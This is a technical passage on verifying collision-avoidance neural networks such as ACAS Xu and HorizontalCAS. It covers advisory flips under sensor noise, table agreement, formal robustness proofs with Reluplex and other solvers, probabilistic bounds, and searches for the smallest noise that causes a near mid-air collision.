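A flip can come from an advisory boundary that is also in the lookup table, a boundary that the network has moved, or a region where the network gives wrong advice and the lookup table doesn't. Comparing the network's advisories with the lookup table's at both the true and the received input distinguishes the first cause from the other two. In the second row of the table below, the network has moved the boundary from 0 to 2 degrees, and in the third row it wrongly advises right between 20 and 22 degrees.

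| Cause | True and received bearing | Table's advisory | Network's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary in the table | 1°, then −1° | Left, then right | Left, then right |
| Moved boundary | 3°, then 1° | Left both times | Left, then right |
| Region of wrong advice | 19°, then 21° | Left both times | Left, then right |

**A boundary in the table.** Any system that chooses between left and right must switch from one to the other at some point, and noise near that point can flip the table's advisory as easily as the network's. In the level encounter described earlier, sensor errors reversed the direction of TCAS II's advice in about half of the runs, and TCAS II uses no neural network. A flip alone therefore doesn't show a defect. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) likewise notes that a rule requiring similar inputs always to receive the same label fails at every legitimate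 boundary.

An alternative is to divide inputs with known labels into clusters until each contains only one label, then search inside the clusters for inputs that flip the network's advisory. This method also tests for specific wrong labels, so an analyst could accept a change from strong left to weak left but not one to strong right.

Near the boundary between a left and a right advisory, either turn may be acceptable, but if the advisory keeps switching, the turns can cancel each other out. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, they found many small regions of HorizontalCAS states in which the networks could advise either strong left or strong right.

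Training errors shift the boundary between two advisories, which is the point where their scores cross. In the worked example, the gap between the scores changes by 0.02 per degree. If each score can be wrong by 0.02, the gap can be wrong by 0.04, and the boundary can move by 0.04/0.02, or 2 degrees. If the gap changed by only 0.004 per degree, the same errors could move the boundary by 10 degrees. When the gap changes more slowly, a given margin protects against more noise, but training errors can move the boundary farther.

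With the boundary at 2 degrees, an intruder at 3 degrees is only 1 degree from a flip instead of 3. An intruder at 1 degree receives the opposite advisory even with perfect sensors. This matters mainly when only one of the two turns avoids a collision.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) searched VerticalCAS for states where the network's advisory could lead to a near midair collision (NMAC) that no later reversal or strengthening would prevent, although another advisory would have left a way to avoid it. In 42,032 searches, all without sensor noise, they found 3,957 such states. Many were at boundaries between advisories. In one case, the safe regions for climbing and descending met at a single point, and the network switched advisories slightly to one side of it.

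No approximation can be expected to switch advisories at exactly the right point, so the test was too strict for any network to pass. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states where at least two advisories are safe, which allows the switch to happen slightly early or late.

The table's boundaries are not exact either. HorizontalCAS has 41 bearing values around the full circle, about 9 degrees apart on average, and the table lookup uses the nearest one. The lookup therefore places any boundary between two neighboring grid points halfway between them. A network that changes its advisory elsewhere in that gap can still match every stored score and may be more accurate.

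A network uses the same weights for many states, so difficulty in fitting one part of the table can cause errors elsewhere. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen traced one region of wrong advice to a penalty in the ACAS Xu table. The table lowers the score for "clear of conflict" when an advisory is already in force and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if both flew straight. Far from the intruder, this score drops abruptly from about 0 to −15 or lower.

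A network's scores change continuously, so it can only approximate such a drop with a steep slope. Training it to do this caused large errors in many other states. Removing the penalty from the training data and adding it back to the network's output by formula made the scores more accurate, even at close range. It also restored the abrupt change at 4,000 ft, where a tiny heading error can lower the score by 15 points. No finite L bounds that change, but the table contains the same change, so a flip there isn't a training error.

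Some apparent errors come from the table itself. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the table against ten rules of sensible behaviour that earlier researchers had used to test the networks. The table broke four of them for at least one previous advisory. A network can therefore disagree with the table and still follow a rule that the table breaks.

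### Wrapped angles and changes of network

Bearing and relative heading both run from −180 to 180 degrees, so two nearly identical directions can have values at opposite ends of the scale. The jump in bearing occurs directly behind the ownship, and the jump in relative heading occurs at the head-on geometry, where the aircraft close fastest. There, an intruder's turn of 0.2 degrees can change its relative heading from 179.9 to −179.9 degrees, which is almost the entire range of the network's input.

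An ordinary network's scores can differ between the two ends of the heading range, even though both ends are the same direction. The m/L bound doesn't help, because it treats headings on either side of this break as almost 360 degrees apart. A robustness test that stops at 180 degrees also misses the states just across the break.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that this break causes extra errors in HorizontalCAS, since VerticalCAS has no angle inputs. In their comparison of network designs, the median error rate was 10 to 100 times higher for HorizontalCAS. But each HorizontalCAS network had only 53,792 training points, compared with about 4 million for VerticalCAS, and the final HorizontalCAS networks matched their table more often than the final VerticalCAS networks did. The evidence that the angle break is the main cause is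 therefore weak.

Christensen and colleagues propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, but leave testing this to future work. At 179.9 and −179.9 degrees, the cosines are identical and the sines differ by only 0.0035. The change therefore removes the break at ±180 degrees, whether or not that break explains their results.

An input error can also change which network is used. HorizontalCAS has networks for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds to loss of vertical separation, and it rounds the time down to the nearest of these. A change from 10.1 to 9.9 seconds therefore switches it from the 10-second network to the 5-second one. In the earlier example, an error in vertical rate made a true time of 24 seconds appear to be 16 or 48, which would replace the 20-second network with the 15- or 40-second one.

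Separately trained networks can give different scores for the same geometry, and the m/L bound applies only within a single network. Some change is justified, because a shorter time to loss of vertical separation calls for more urgent action. However, Boniol and colleagues found signs that this time influences the ACAS Xu table's advisories less than the other inputs, and they question whether it was the best variable to divide the networks by. If they are right, a sudden change between neighbouring time bands may result more from training than from the table.

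The previous advisory also determines which network is used, so one flip can affect the next decision even if the sensor error is gone by then. A table also depends on the previous advisory, but its designers computed the scores for all previous advisories together. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) criticise most verification research for focusing on single decisions, an approach that can't reveal such effects.

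### How closely the networks match their tables

Agreement with the table is the usual measure of training quality, but the published figures come from different networks and test sets.

| Networks | Test set | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single large ACAS Xu network, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen | All table states | 98.0% |
| 40 HorizontalCAS networks, Julian and Kochenderfer | Overall figure | 97.9% |
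| 9 VerticalCAS networks, Julian and Kochenderfer | Overall figure, for networks limited to level intruders | 94.9% |
| 40 HorizontalCAS networks, Christensen and colleagues | All table states | 99.65% |
| 9 VerticalCAS networks, Christensen and colleagues | All table states | 97.77% |
| 5 of the 45 early-prototype networks, Boniol and colleagues | States where the table advises clear of conflict | 92.3–98.5% |
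| The same 5 networks | States where the table advises a turn | 57.4–70.0% |

Christensen and colleagues obtained their high figures partly by training the networks to output only the best advisory. They also trained and tested on the same complete tables, which is reasonable for compressing a known table but doesn't measure how the networks perform at states between grid points.

The last two rows, from April 2026, show how an average can hide poor agreement on turns. "Clear of conflict" covers a large, fairly uniform part of the table, so it is easy to imitate. Suppose it accounts for 95% of all states. The first network that Boniol and colleagues tested matched 97.8% of the "clear of conflict" states and 57.4% of the turn states, so its overall agreement would be just under 96%, barely above the 95% that a program would score by always returning "clear of conflict".

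The system has to act in the turn states, and their regions are narrower, so a small input change is more likely to cross a boundary. The 30–43% disagreement counts all errors equally, whether the network advises weak left instead of strong left, advises a turn in the wrong direction, or misses an alert. The paper doesn't break the errors down by type, so the figure can't be read as a rate of dangerous advice.

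The comparison may also make the networks look worse than they are. Boniol and colleagues used tables with roughly 450 million states in total, about 90 million for each previous advisory, while the table in the original training work had 120 million. The networks may therefore have imitated a different version of the table. Each network also covers only one time band, and Boniol and colleagues don't state whether the test states stayed within it. These uncertainties could explain part of the difference from the 90–94% agreement on turns reported in 2018, as could the much larger network used in that test. The low figures are a good reason to report turn states separately, but they are weaker evidence of how often the networks depart from the table they were trained on.

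Agreement with the table at grid points is a poor measure of how well a network tolerates noise. Two networks can match the table equally often but differ greatly in how much input error it takes to change their advisories. Even a network that copies the table perfectly will switch advisories wherever the table does. In noisy simulations, the final set of 45 networks in the 2018 study had about as many near midair collisions (NMACs) as the table.

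Most outside researchers can't tell whether a flip in the early-prototype networks is a training error or a boundary correctly copied from the table they were trained on, because the training data are not public. The tests in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) have this limitation. They used 25 random reference inputs, five for each advisory so that "clear of conflict" wouldn't dominate, and varied the range and bearing by up to 5% of their full ranges. The tables for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are public, so anyone can check flips in those networks against the tables.

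## Proving that a single decision will not flip

Running a network on noisy inputs can reveal a flip but can't rule one out, because untested inputs always remain between any two test points. Verification tools check every input in a region at once by treating the network as a system of equations. An exact search can find a flip within a given distance or prove that there isn't one, whereas the margin bound m/L is often much smaller than the distance to the nearest real flip.

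### The formal question

A network is locally robust at an input x, for perturbations of size δ, if:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, the best-scoring advisory at x′ is the same as at x

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change in any single input, so the allowed inputs x′ form a box around x in which every input can be wrong by up to δ at the same time.

An early-prototype network issues the advisory with the lowest score. If a is the advisory at x, robustness requires Q(x′, a) < Q(x′, b) for every x′ in the box and each of the four other advisories b. A solver searches for a counterexample, an x′ in the box at which another advisory scores as low as a or lower. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. Otherwise it returns the counterexample, and anyone can confirm the flip by running the network on that input.

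### Splitting the box into linear pieces

Each unit in a hidden layer applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and in both states its output is a linear function of its input. Each pattern of on and off units applies in its own part of the box. Within that part, the whole network is a linear formula, so standard methods can quickly find the smallest gap between two scores.

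A made-up network with one input and two units shows how this works. The input e is the bearing error in degrees, and D is the rival's score minus the current advisory's, so the advisory stays the same while D is positive:

h₁ = max(0, e + 1)

h₂ = max(0, e − 3)

D(e) = 2 − h₁ + 3h₂

For errors of up to 4 degrees either way, the box has three pieces.

| Error | h₁ | h₂ | Gap D |
|---|---|---|---|
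| −4° to −1° | Off | Off | 2 |
| −1° to 3° | On | Off | 1 − e |
| 3° to 4° | On | On | 2e − 8 |

The solver can discard the fourth pattern, with h₁ off and h₂ on, because no error is both below −1 and above 3. In the second piece, the gap D reaches zero at an error of 1 degree. The solver could return e = 2 as a counterexample, since D is −1 there.

A smaller box is easier to check. If the error e is at most 0.5 degrees in either direction, e + 1 is always positive and e − 3 is always negative, so neither unit can change state. That leaves only the formula 1 − e, whose lowest value is 0.5, which proves that the advisory can't flip.

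Each early-prototype network has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁹⁰) on/off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Practical solvers have to rule out most patterns without checking each one.

### Finding the smallest flip

A single query gives a yes or no for one value of δ. Binary search over δ then estimates the smallest perturbation that flips the advisory. This works because a proof for one box also covers every smaller box, and a counterexample in one box is also in every larger one.

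In the example above, the solver finds a flip at δ = 4 and proves robustness at δ = 0.5. It also finds a flip at the midpoint, 2.25, and at the next midpoint, 1.375, but proves robustness at the third, 0.9375. The smallest δ that allows a flip therefore lies between 0.9375 and 1.375 degrees, and each further query halves the interval.

A counterexample can speed up the search. If the solver finds a flip at 1.2 degrees while checking the 2.25-degree box, the upper limit drops straight to 1.2 degrees. But if a query runs out of time, the search may not be able to narrow the interval any further.

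### Reluplex and the ten properties

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly corrects values that break a constraint. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU unit's output to differ from the value its input requires, then repairs the mismatch later. It splits the unit into separate on and off cases only if the mismatch remains after five repairs.

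As it works, the solver narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often fixes the unit's state without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each in 93 seconds or less, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

They then checked ten properties that sensible advice should satisfy. In the table, "COC" means "clear of conflict", and the times exclude runs that timed out.

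| Property | Encounter | Required output | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder about 56,000 ft away or more, and much slower | COC score at most 1,500 | Holds for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | COC is not the worst advisory | Holds for 1 network, fails for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, flying towards the ownship | COC is not the best | Holds for 42 networks | 7.8 |
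| 4 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, flying away more slowly | COC is not the best | Holds for 42 networks | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder 250–400 ft away, approaching from the left | Strong right | Holds for 1 network | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 ft away, over 40° to either side | COC | Holds for 1 network | 50.1 |
| 7 | 100 seconds to loss of vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out | |
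| 8 | 100 seconds to loss of vertical separation, intruder behind, weak left in force | Weak left or COC | Fails for 1 network | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000–7,000 ft away, approaching from the right, weak right in force | Strong left | Holds for 1 network | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 ft away, over 40° to the left, strong left in force | COC | Holds for 1 network | 5.5 |

The failure of property 8 exposed a training error. The counterexample was an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table, and signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations. The 35 failures of property 2 were less serious. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder, and Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable.

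Some of the proofs are much narrower than their descriptions suggest. Property 6 sounds like a general rule about distant intruders, but its formal version covers only relative headings from −180 to about −179.7 degrees. Properties 5, 9 and 10 also cover bands less than 0.6 degrees wide, and all four bands stop where the heading scale wraps around. A heading error of 1 degree would take the encounter outside the proven region, and the earlier tracking example produced an error of 7 degrees.

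### The first robustness tests

Katz and colleagues also tested how much error particular decisions can tolerate, which none of the ten properties measures. They chose one network and five arbitrary inputs, and tested each input with five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Input | Largest δ proved robust | Smallest δ with a flip | Total time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.1 | None found | 123 |
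| 3 | 0.1 | None found | 24 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.1 | None found | 341 |

The paper doesn't state the units of δ. If δ uses the same scaling as training, a value of 0.025 is 2.5% of each input's range, which would allow a bearing error of 9 degrees and a range error of about 1,500 ft. Even the two weaker decisions would then tolerate a fairly large error. But five inputs to one of 45 networks are far too few to describe the whole set. Flips are also most likely near the boundaries between advisories, and arbitrary inputs may fall well away from those boundaries.

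Proofs generally took longer for larger boxes. For input 5, the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1. Finding a flip can be quick if the solver happens to search the right region early. For input 4, it found one in 2 seconds at 0.1 but took 19 minutes to find one at 0.05.

Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, which requires that any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in the input space, have scores that differ by at most a set amount. Checking this requires two linked copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and they managed the check only for small networks.

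None of these proofs is strictly guaranteed to be correct, because Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. The program monitors the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but a "no flip" result could still be wrong.

### What current solvers do differently

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN won the two latest rounds, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

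α,β-CROWN begins with an estimate instead of an exact search. When a unit could be either on or off, the tool encloses its output between straight lines. If the sum z entering a unit lies between −1 and 3, for example, the output can't exceed 0.75(z + 1), the line that joins the two ends of the curve. Passing such lines through every layer gives a lower limit on the gap between two scores for the whole box. If that limit is positive, the advisory can't flip. If it isn't, the tool splits the box or one of the units and repeats the calculation on each part, where the lines fit more closely. Graphics processors can handle many of these parts at once.

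Both rounds included the ACAS Xu problems, a set of 186 instances that each pair a network with a property. The rules allow at most six hours for a whole set, or an average of 116 seconds per instance. This is a limit, not a measured solving time, and a tool that exceeds the limit on an instance scores nothing for it. The tests that Reluplex completed in 2017 took much longer, averaging about 88 minutes, though on different hardware and a slightly different selection of problems.

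The scoring strongly discourages wrong answers, since a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and an incorrect result loses 150. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted box, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers began requiring the input to lie exactly within the box. Near a boundary, two advisories can have nearly equal scores, so rounding alone can determine which ranks first. If the flip depends on a difference of less than 0.0001 between advisory scores, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count its answer as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

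### Comparing small-drone networks with their table

In 2020, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks of their own from a table they could inspect, so they could check the networks' advice against it (*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*). The table came from an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, and had 121 million states. The networks matched the table's advice in 94.4% of those states.

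The researchers enclosed neighbouring table points in boxes, each containing only points with the same advisory, so the places where the table changes its advice fell in the gaps between boxes. They then used a solver called Marabou to check whether the network gave the table's advisory throughout each box.

When Marabou found a counterexample, the program divided the box into four and checked each part again. It stopped when every side was down to about 5% of that input's full range, and counted any part that still failed as not robust. The result for each box is the share of its volume where the network provably agrees with the table:

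robust share = (total volume − volume of failed parts) / total volume

Irfan and colleagues left out five networks because they covered cases where the table always advises clear of conflict. For the other 45, they sampled about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all. The median robust share was 99.66% and the mean was 97.68%. Four networks fell below 95%, and the worst had 67.03%. Every network had at least one counterexample. The median check took 3 seconds, but three boxes needed 96 processor threads and up to 45 minutes.

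These percentages could be too low or too high as measures of tolerance to sensor error. A whole part counts as failed even if the wrong advice occupies only a corner of it, which lowers the percentage. Skipping the gaps between boxes can raise it, because a small error is most likely to change the advisory there. Some of those gaps aren't near a boundary, and Irfan and colleagues left them for later work. The robust share weights common and rare encounters equally, so 99.66% of the volume doesn't mean that 99.66% of decisions in flight would be robust.

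The mean robust share is higher than the 94.4% agreement at table points. Much of the disagreement may be near boundaries, where the boxes are small or absent.

### From worst case to probability

A local robustness test fails if any error in the box flips the advisory, however unlikely that error is. Probabilistic verification instead assumes a distribution for the input error and bounds the probability of a bad output.

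The calculation divides the input space into boxes and tries to prove that each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding up the probabilities then gives a guaranteed interval:

total probability of safe boxes ≤ P(safe output) ≤ 1 − total probability of unsafe boxes

In the earlier example with two turns, the true bearing was 3 degrees, the filtered error had a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and an error of more than 3 degrees to the left flipped the advisory. Suppose a solver proves that the advisory holds for errors from 2.9 degrees left to 8 degrees right, and that it flips for errors from 3.1 to 8 degrees left. The probability that the advisory holds is then between 92.6% and 94.0%. The exact value is 93.3%, and smaller boxes around the boundary would narrow the interval.

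This takes much more computation with five inputs, because the number of boxes grows quickly. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by choosing where to cut. Its program samples inputs, keeps mainly those near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and uses them to place the cuts along that boundary. It always works next on the undecided box with the highest probability.

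For nine early-prototype networks tested on property 2, the lower limits on the probability of a safe output ranged from 91.3% to 98.5% and the upper limits from 97.2% to 100%. The intervals were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide. Calculating the limits took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes per network with parallel computing. An older method, ProbStar, was slower and gave wider intervals for all nine, though it ran on a conventional processor instead of a graphics card. The basic branch-and-bound method from 2024 hadn't finished any of the nine after two hours.

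For the network labelled 3-1, the limits put the chance of an unsafe output between 2.8% and 7.7%, but this is not a rate of dangerous advice. The original property 2 says that "clear of conflict" must not be the worst advisory when a slow intruder is far away. Li and colleagues describe it as a rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory, which would count sensible advice as unsafe in the same encounter. Whether they tested a different rule or only described it wrongly, the results are better evidence of the method's speed and precision than of the networks' safety.

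The probability also depends on the assumed distribution of errors. Li and colleagues use a bell-shaped distribution, which suits random noise but not a faulty altimeter. The result covers only one decision. If the error drifts slowly, a flip in one second makes another in the next second more likely, so the chance of a flip over an entire encounter can't be calculated from the probability for one decision alone.

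### Robust advice can be wrong, and flips can be harmless

A local robustness proof compares a network's advisory only with the same network's advisories for nearby inputs, so it can't show that the advisory is correct. One of the invented networks in the previous section wrongly advised a right turn for bearings between 20 and 22 degrees. At 21 degrees, a solver could prove that no error below 1 degree changes the advisory, even though the advisory is wrong. Comparing the network with its table, as Irfan and colleagues did, catches this kind of mistake, but only if the table is right.

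A flip may do no harm. Irfan and colleagues found counterexamples in every network they tested, but when they analysed repeated decisions at one pair of aircraft speeds, they proved that the aircraft would never come close enough for an NMAC. That proof assumed constant speeds, exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight.

Whether a flip is dangerous depends on the time left and the decisions that follow. The next sensor report may restore the original advisory before the aircraft has turned more than a few degrees, but a flip can also affect later decisions, because each decision takes the previous advisory as an input.

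## The smallest noise that steers an aircraft into a collision

To find out when flips lead to an NMAC, an analyst has to follow a series of decisions. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, January 2024) introduced a method for this. It allows an error at every decision and finds the smallest limit on those errors at which they can bring two aircraft within 500 ft of each other.

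For the early-prototype networks, the lowest limit in the samples was 0.63% of each input's range, or about 385 ft of distance and 2.3 degrees of bearing and relative heading. TCAS antennas often produce larger bearing errors. However, the method picks the most harmful error at each step, and random noise would almost never match those errors for long.

### The noisy step and the noise bound

The method treats a flight as a series of steps, with one decision in each:

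xᵢ₊₁ = h(xᵢ, g(f(xᵢ + dᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the true encounter state and dᵢ is the perturbation at that step. The network f turns the noisy inputs into five scores, g selects the best-scoring advisory, and h moves both aircraft forward to the next decision. Because the perturbation appears only in the network's input and the aircraft move from their true positions, an error affects the flight only if it changes the advisory.

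Two different errors that produce the same advisory therefore lead to the same next state. An error can take infinitely many values, but the network has only five outputs, so ten decisions allow at most 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different flights. This makes an exact search possible, but the method works only for controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions.

The noise bound of a flight is the largest perturbation at any of its steps:

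D = maxᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The size of a perturbation is again the largest error in any one input, as a percentage of that input's range. The distance input runs from 0 to 60,760 ft and each angle covers 360 degrees, so a 1% perturbation allows errors of up to about 608 ft in distance and 3.6 degrees in each angle.

D depends only on the step with the largest error, so it doesn't reflect how often errors occur. A flight with a 0.5% error at each of twenty steps has a bound of 0.5%, which is lower than the bound for a flight with a single 0.7% error and correct readings at every other step.

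### Searching the tree of possible flights

The search builds a tree in which each branch is an advisory. At each new state, the program first runs the network without input error to find the advisory that needs none. For each of the other four advisories, a solver finds the smallest error that would make the network issue it. The program then follows the untried branch that needs the least error anywhere in the tree. It stops when a branch ends in a near mid-air collision.

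The program uses the verification tool nnenum as its solver and finds each smallest error by binary search, as in the single-decision tests described earlier. The search starts from the full input range and takes about 14 queries per advisory to narrow each error to within 0.01% of that range, or about 6 ft and 0.04 degrees.

The following example uses invented numbers, two advisories and a limit of three decisions.

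| Order tried | Advisories so far | Least error for the latest one | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 | Continues |
| 2 | Left, left | 0 | Continues |
| 3 | Left, left, left | 0 | No NMAC |
| 4 | Right | 0.5% | Continues |
| 5 | Right, right | 0 | Continues |
| 6 | Right, right, right | 0 | No NMAC |
| 7 | Right, left | 0.3% | Continues |
| 8 | Right, left, left | 0 | No NMAC |
| 9 | Right, left, right | 0.4% | NMAC |

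Without errors, the network turns left three times and avoids the intruder. The alternative that needs the smallest error is a right turn at the first decision, which takes an error of 0.5%. With no further errors, the network would then keep turning right and still avoid the intruder. But errors of 0.3% and 0.4% at the next two decisions make it reverse direction twice, so the turns largely cancel out.

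The path to the NMAC needs errors of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.4%, so its noise bound is the largest of these, 0.5%. The search leaves three branches untried: "right, right, left" at 0.7%, "left, right" at 0.8%, and "left, left, right" at 1.2%. Each already needs more than 0.5%, so following it further can't lead to a collision with a lower noise bound.

### Why the first NMAC found needs the least noise

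The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the tree in the example contained another path to an NMAC with a bound of 0.45%, so that every step on it needed an error of 0.45% or less. Until the search finished that path, the path's next step would always be among the untried branches. The search would therefore have followed the path to its NMAC before trying the first right turn, which needs 0.5%. The same argument works for any tree and any pair of bounds.

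The search is useful even if it stops early. After the third row of the example, the smallest error that any untried branch needs is 0.5%. This proves that errors below 0.5% can't cause an NMAC within three decisions, though an error of 0.5% might still be enough.

A forward search needs a limit on flight length. A good controller avoids collisions when its inputs are exact, so without a limit the search could follow the zero-error branch forever and never try the others.

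The number of possible flights also grows fivefold with every decision, reaching about 10²¹ after thirty. Krish and colleagues acknowledge that the method is practical only when the search can find an NMAC after trying a small fraction of those flights.

### Running the search backward

For the aircraft networks, Krish and colleagues work backward from the collision. They place the two aircraft 500 ft apart and reverse the last step of flight for each possible turn, which gives a set of earlier states. For each state, the solver finds the smallest error that would make the network issue the turn leading to the collision. The search ends at a safe starting state, which they define as one where the network would issue "clear of conflict" twice in a row.

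Working backward greatly reduces the number of states to sample. The final positions all lie on a circle of 500 ft radius around the intruder, whereas an encounter can begin anywhere within the networks' operating range of 60,760 ft, an area almost 15,000 times that of the circle. A backward search also doesn't need a time limit, because with enough error it eventually reaches a safe start.

In a forward search, exactly one advisory at each state needs no sensor error, but in a backward search there may be several earlier states from which the network's advisories would lead to the collision without error, or none. Which network is used at each earlier state also depends on the previous advisory, which a backward search hasn't reached yet. Bak and Tran, who also worked backward from collisions with these networks, therefore tried all five possible previous advisories at every step.

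If the zero-error branches lead back to a safe start, the networks cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC) even with perfect sensors. Krish and colleagues report only cases that would have been safe without noise.

The 0.63% result uses a definition of a safe start that is fairly easy to satisfy. Bak and Tran, by contrast, required the aircraft to begin more than 60,760 ft apart. Extending a path further back can raise its noise bound but can't lower it, so requiring every encounter to begin at long range might have given a higher result.

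Each backward search covers one final position and heading. Krish and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose which positions and headings to test. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next promising candidate. It came close to the lowest known bound after about 110 searches, while random sampling needed more than 200 on average.

### Results for the aircraft networks

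In these tests, range, bearing and relative heading can contain errors, but both aircraft's speeds are fixed. The ownship flies at 800 ft per second. The paper gives the intruder's speed as 5,000 ft per second, probably a misprint for 500, since the networks accept intruder speeds only up to 1,200.

Krish and colleagues repeated the search with different combinations of noisy inputs. This table converts their percentages into feet and degrees.

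| Inputs with errors | Noise bound | Range error | Bearing error | Relative heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.63% | 385 ft | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| Bearing and relative heading | 0.85% | | 3.1° | 3.0° |
| Range and bearing | 1.30% | 787 ft | 4.6° | |
| Bearing only | 1.38% | | 4.96° | |
| Range and relative heading | 2.14% | 1,301 ft | | 7.7° |
| Relative heading only | 2.25% | | | 8.1° |
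| Range only | Over 10% | Over 6,076 ft | | |

One of the paper's tables lists the angle errors in its first row as 0.0398 and 0.0397 degrees, but the unit must be radians. 0.0398 radians is 2.28 degrees, which matches the stated 0.63% of a full circle. Reading the figures as degrees would make the networks seem 57 times more sensitive to angle errors than they are.

The system is most sensitive to errors in bearing. A bearing error of 4.96 degrees (1.38% of a full circle) is enough on its own to steer an aircraft into a collision, compared with 8.1 degrees for relative heading. The two angles have the same scale, so the errors can be compared directly. Adding range errors to bearing errors lowers the bound only from 1.38% to 1.30%. Adding relative heading errors lowers it to 0.85%.

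Comparisons with range are harder because a percentage of each input's span gives equal weight to quantities that sensors measure with very different accuracy. For the modelled TCAS sensor, a range error of 385 ft would be nearly eight standard deviations, while a bearing error of 2.3 degrees would be less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The row with exact range is therefore more realistic for such a sensor than the headline result, and in that row a collision requires an error of about 3 degrees in each angle.

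None of the sampled collision paths began with a tail chase, where one aircraft follows the other. The aircraft close slowly in that position, which leaves more time to correct a mistake. Errors below 1% could not produce any of the sampled collisions from some other starting regions either. The paths were asymmetrical between left and right, which fits earlier evidence that the networks' individual decisions are too.

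### One wrong second or many

Most of the aircraft paths needed an error at more than 75% of their steps, and the largest errors tended to come near the end. No path reached an NMAC with an error at only one step.

A simple calculation shows why a wrong advisory lasting one second is often harmless if the system acts early. Suppose the intruder approaches head-on in a straight line and the ownship travels at 800 ft per second. The table shows how far strong turns move the ownship from its original line.

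| Advisories | Sideways movement in 10 seconds | Sideways movement in 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong turn in one direction | 2,047 ft | 748 ft |
| First second in the wrong direction, then correct | 1,279 ft | 292 ft |
| Direction alternates every second | 209 ft | 126 ft |

With six seconds left, one second of the wrong advisory is enough to cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The same error with ten seconds left still leaves the aircraft well over 500 ft apart, but alternating turns do not.

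The absence of single-error collisions from the results doesn't show that a single large error, such as one caused by a faulty sensor, is harmless. The search minimizes the largest error along a path, so once it has accepted an error of 0.63% at one step, further errors up to that size don't raise the bound. A path with fifteen errors of 0.6% therefore ranks ahead of a path with one error of 3%, and the search would never report the second. The results show that the collision path with the smallest maximum error usually involves sustained errors.

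### Random errors and constant errors

The noise bound gives the size of the errors but not their likelihood, which depends partly on whether they vary at random from one second to the next.

Suppose a path leads to an NMAC only if the bearing error is at least 3 degrees to the left at 15 decisions. These numbers are invented but similar in size to the results above. The table compares four kinds of bell-shaped or constant error.

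| Type of bearing error | Chance at one decision | Chance at all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation 2° | 6.7% | About 2 in 10¹⁸ |
| Independent, standard deviation 10° | 38% | About 1 in 2 million |
| Constant during the encounter, varying between encounters with standard deviation 2° | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Constant 5° to the left, plus independent errors with standard deviation 1° | 98% | 71% |

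If the errors are independent, the chance for all 15 decisions is the chance at one decision raised to the 15th power. In the first row, that is 0.067¹⁵, which is practically zero. If the error is constant, one draw sets it for all 15 decisions, so the chance stays at 6.7%.

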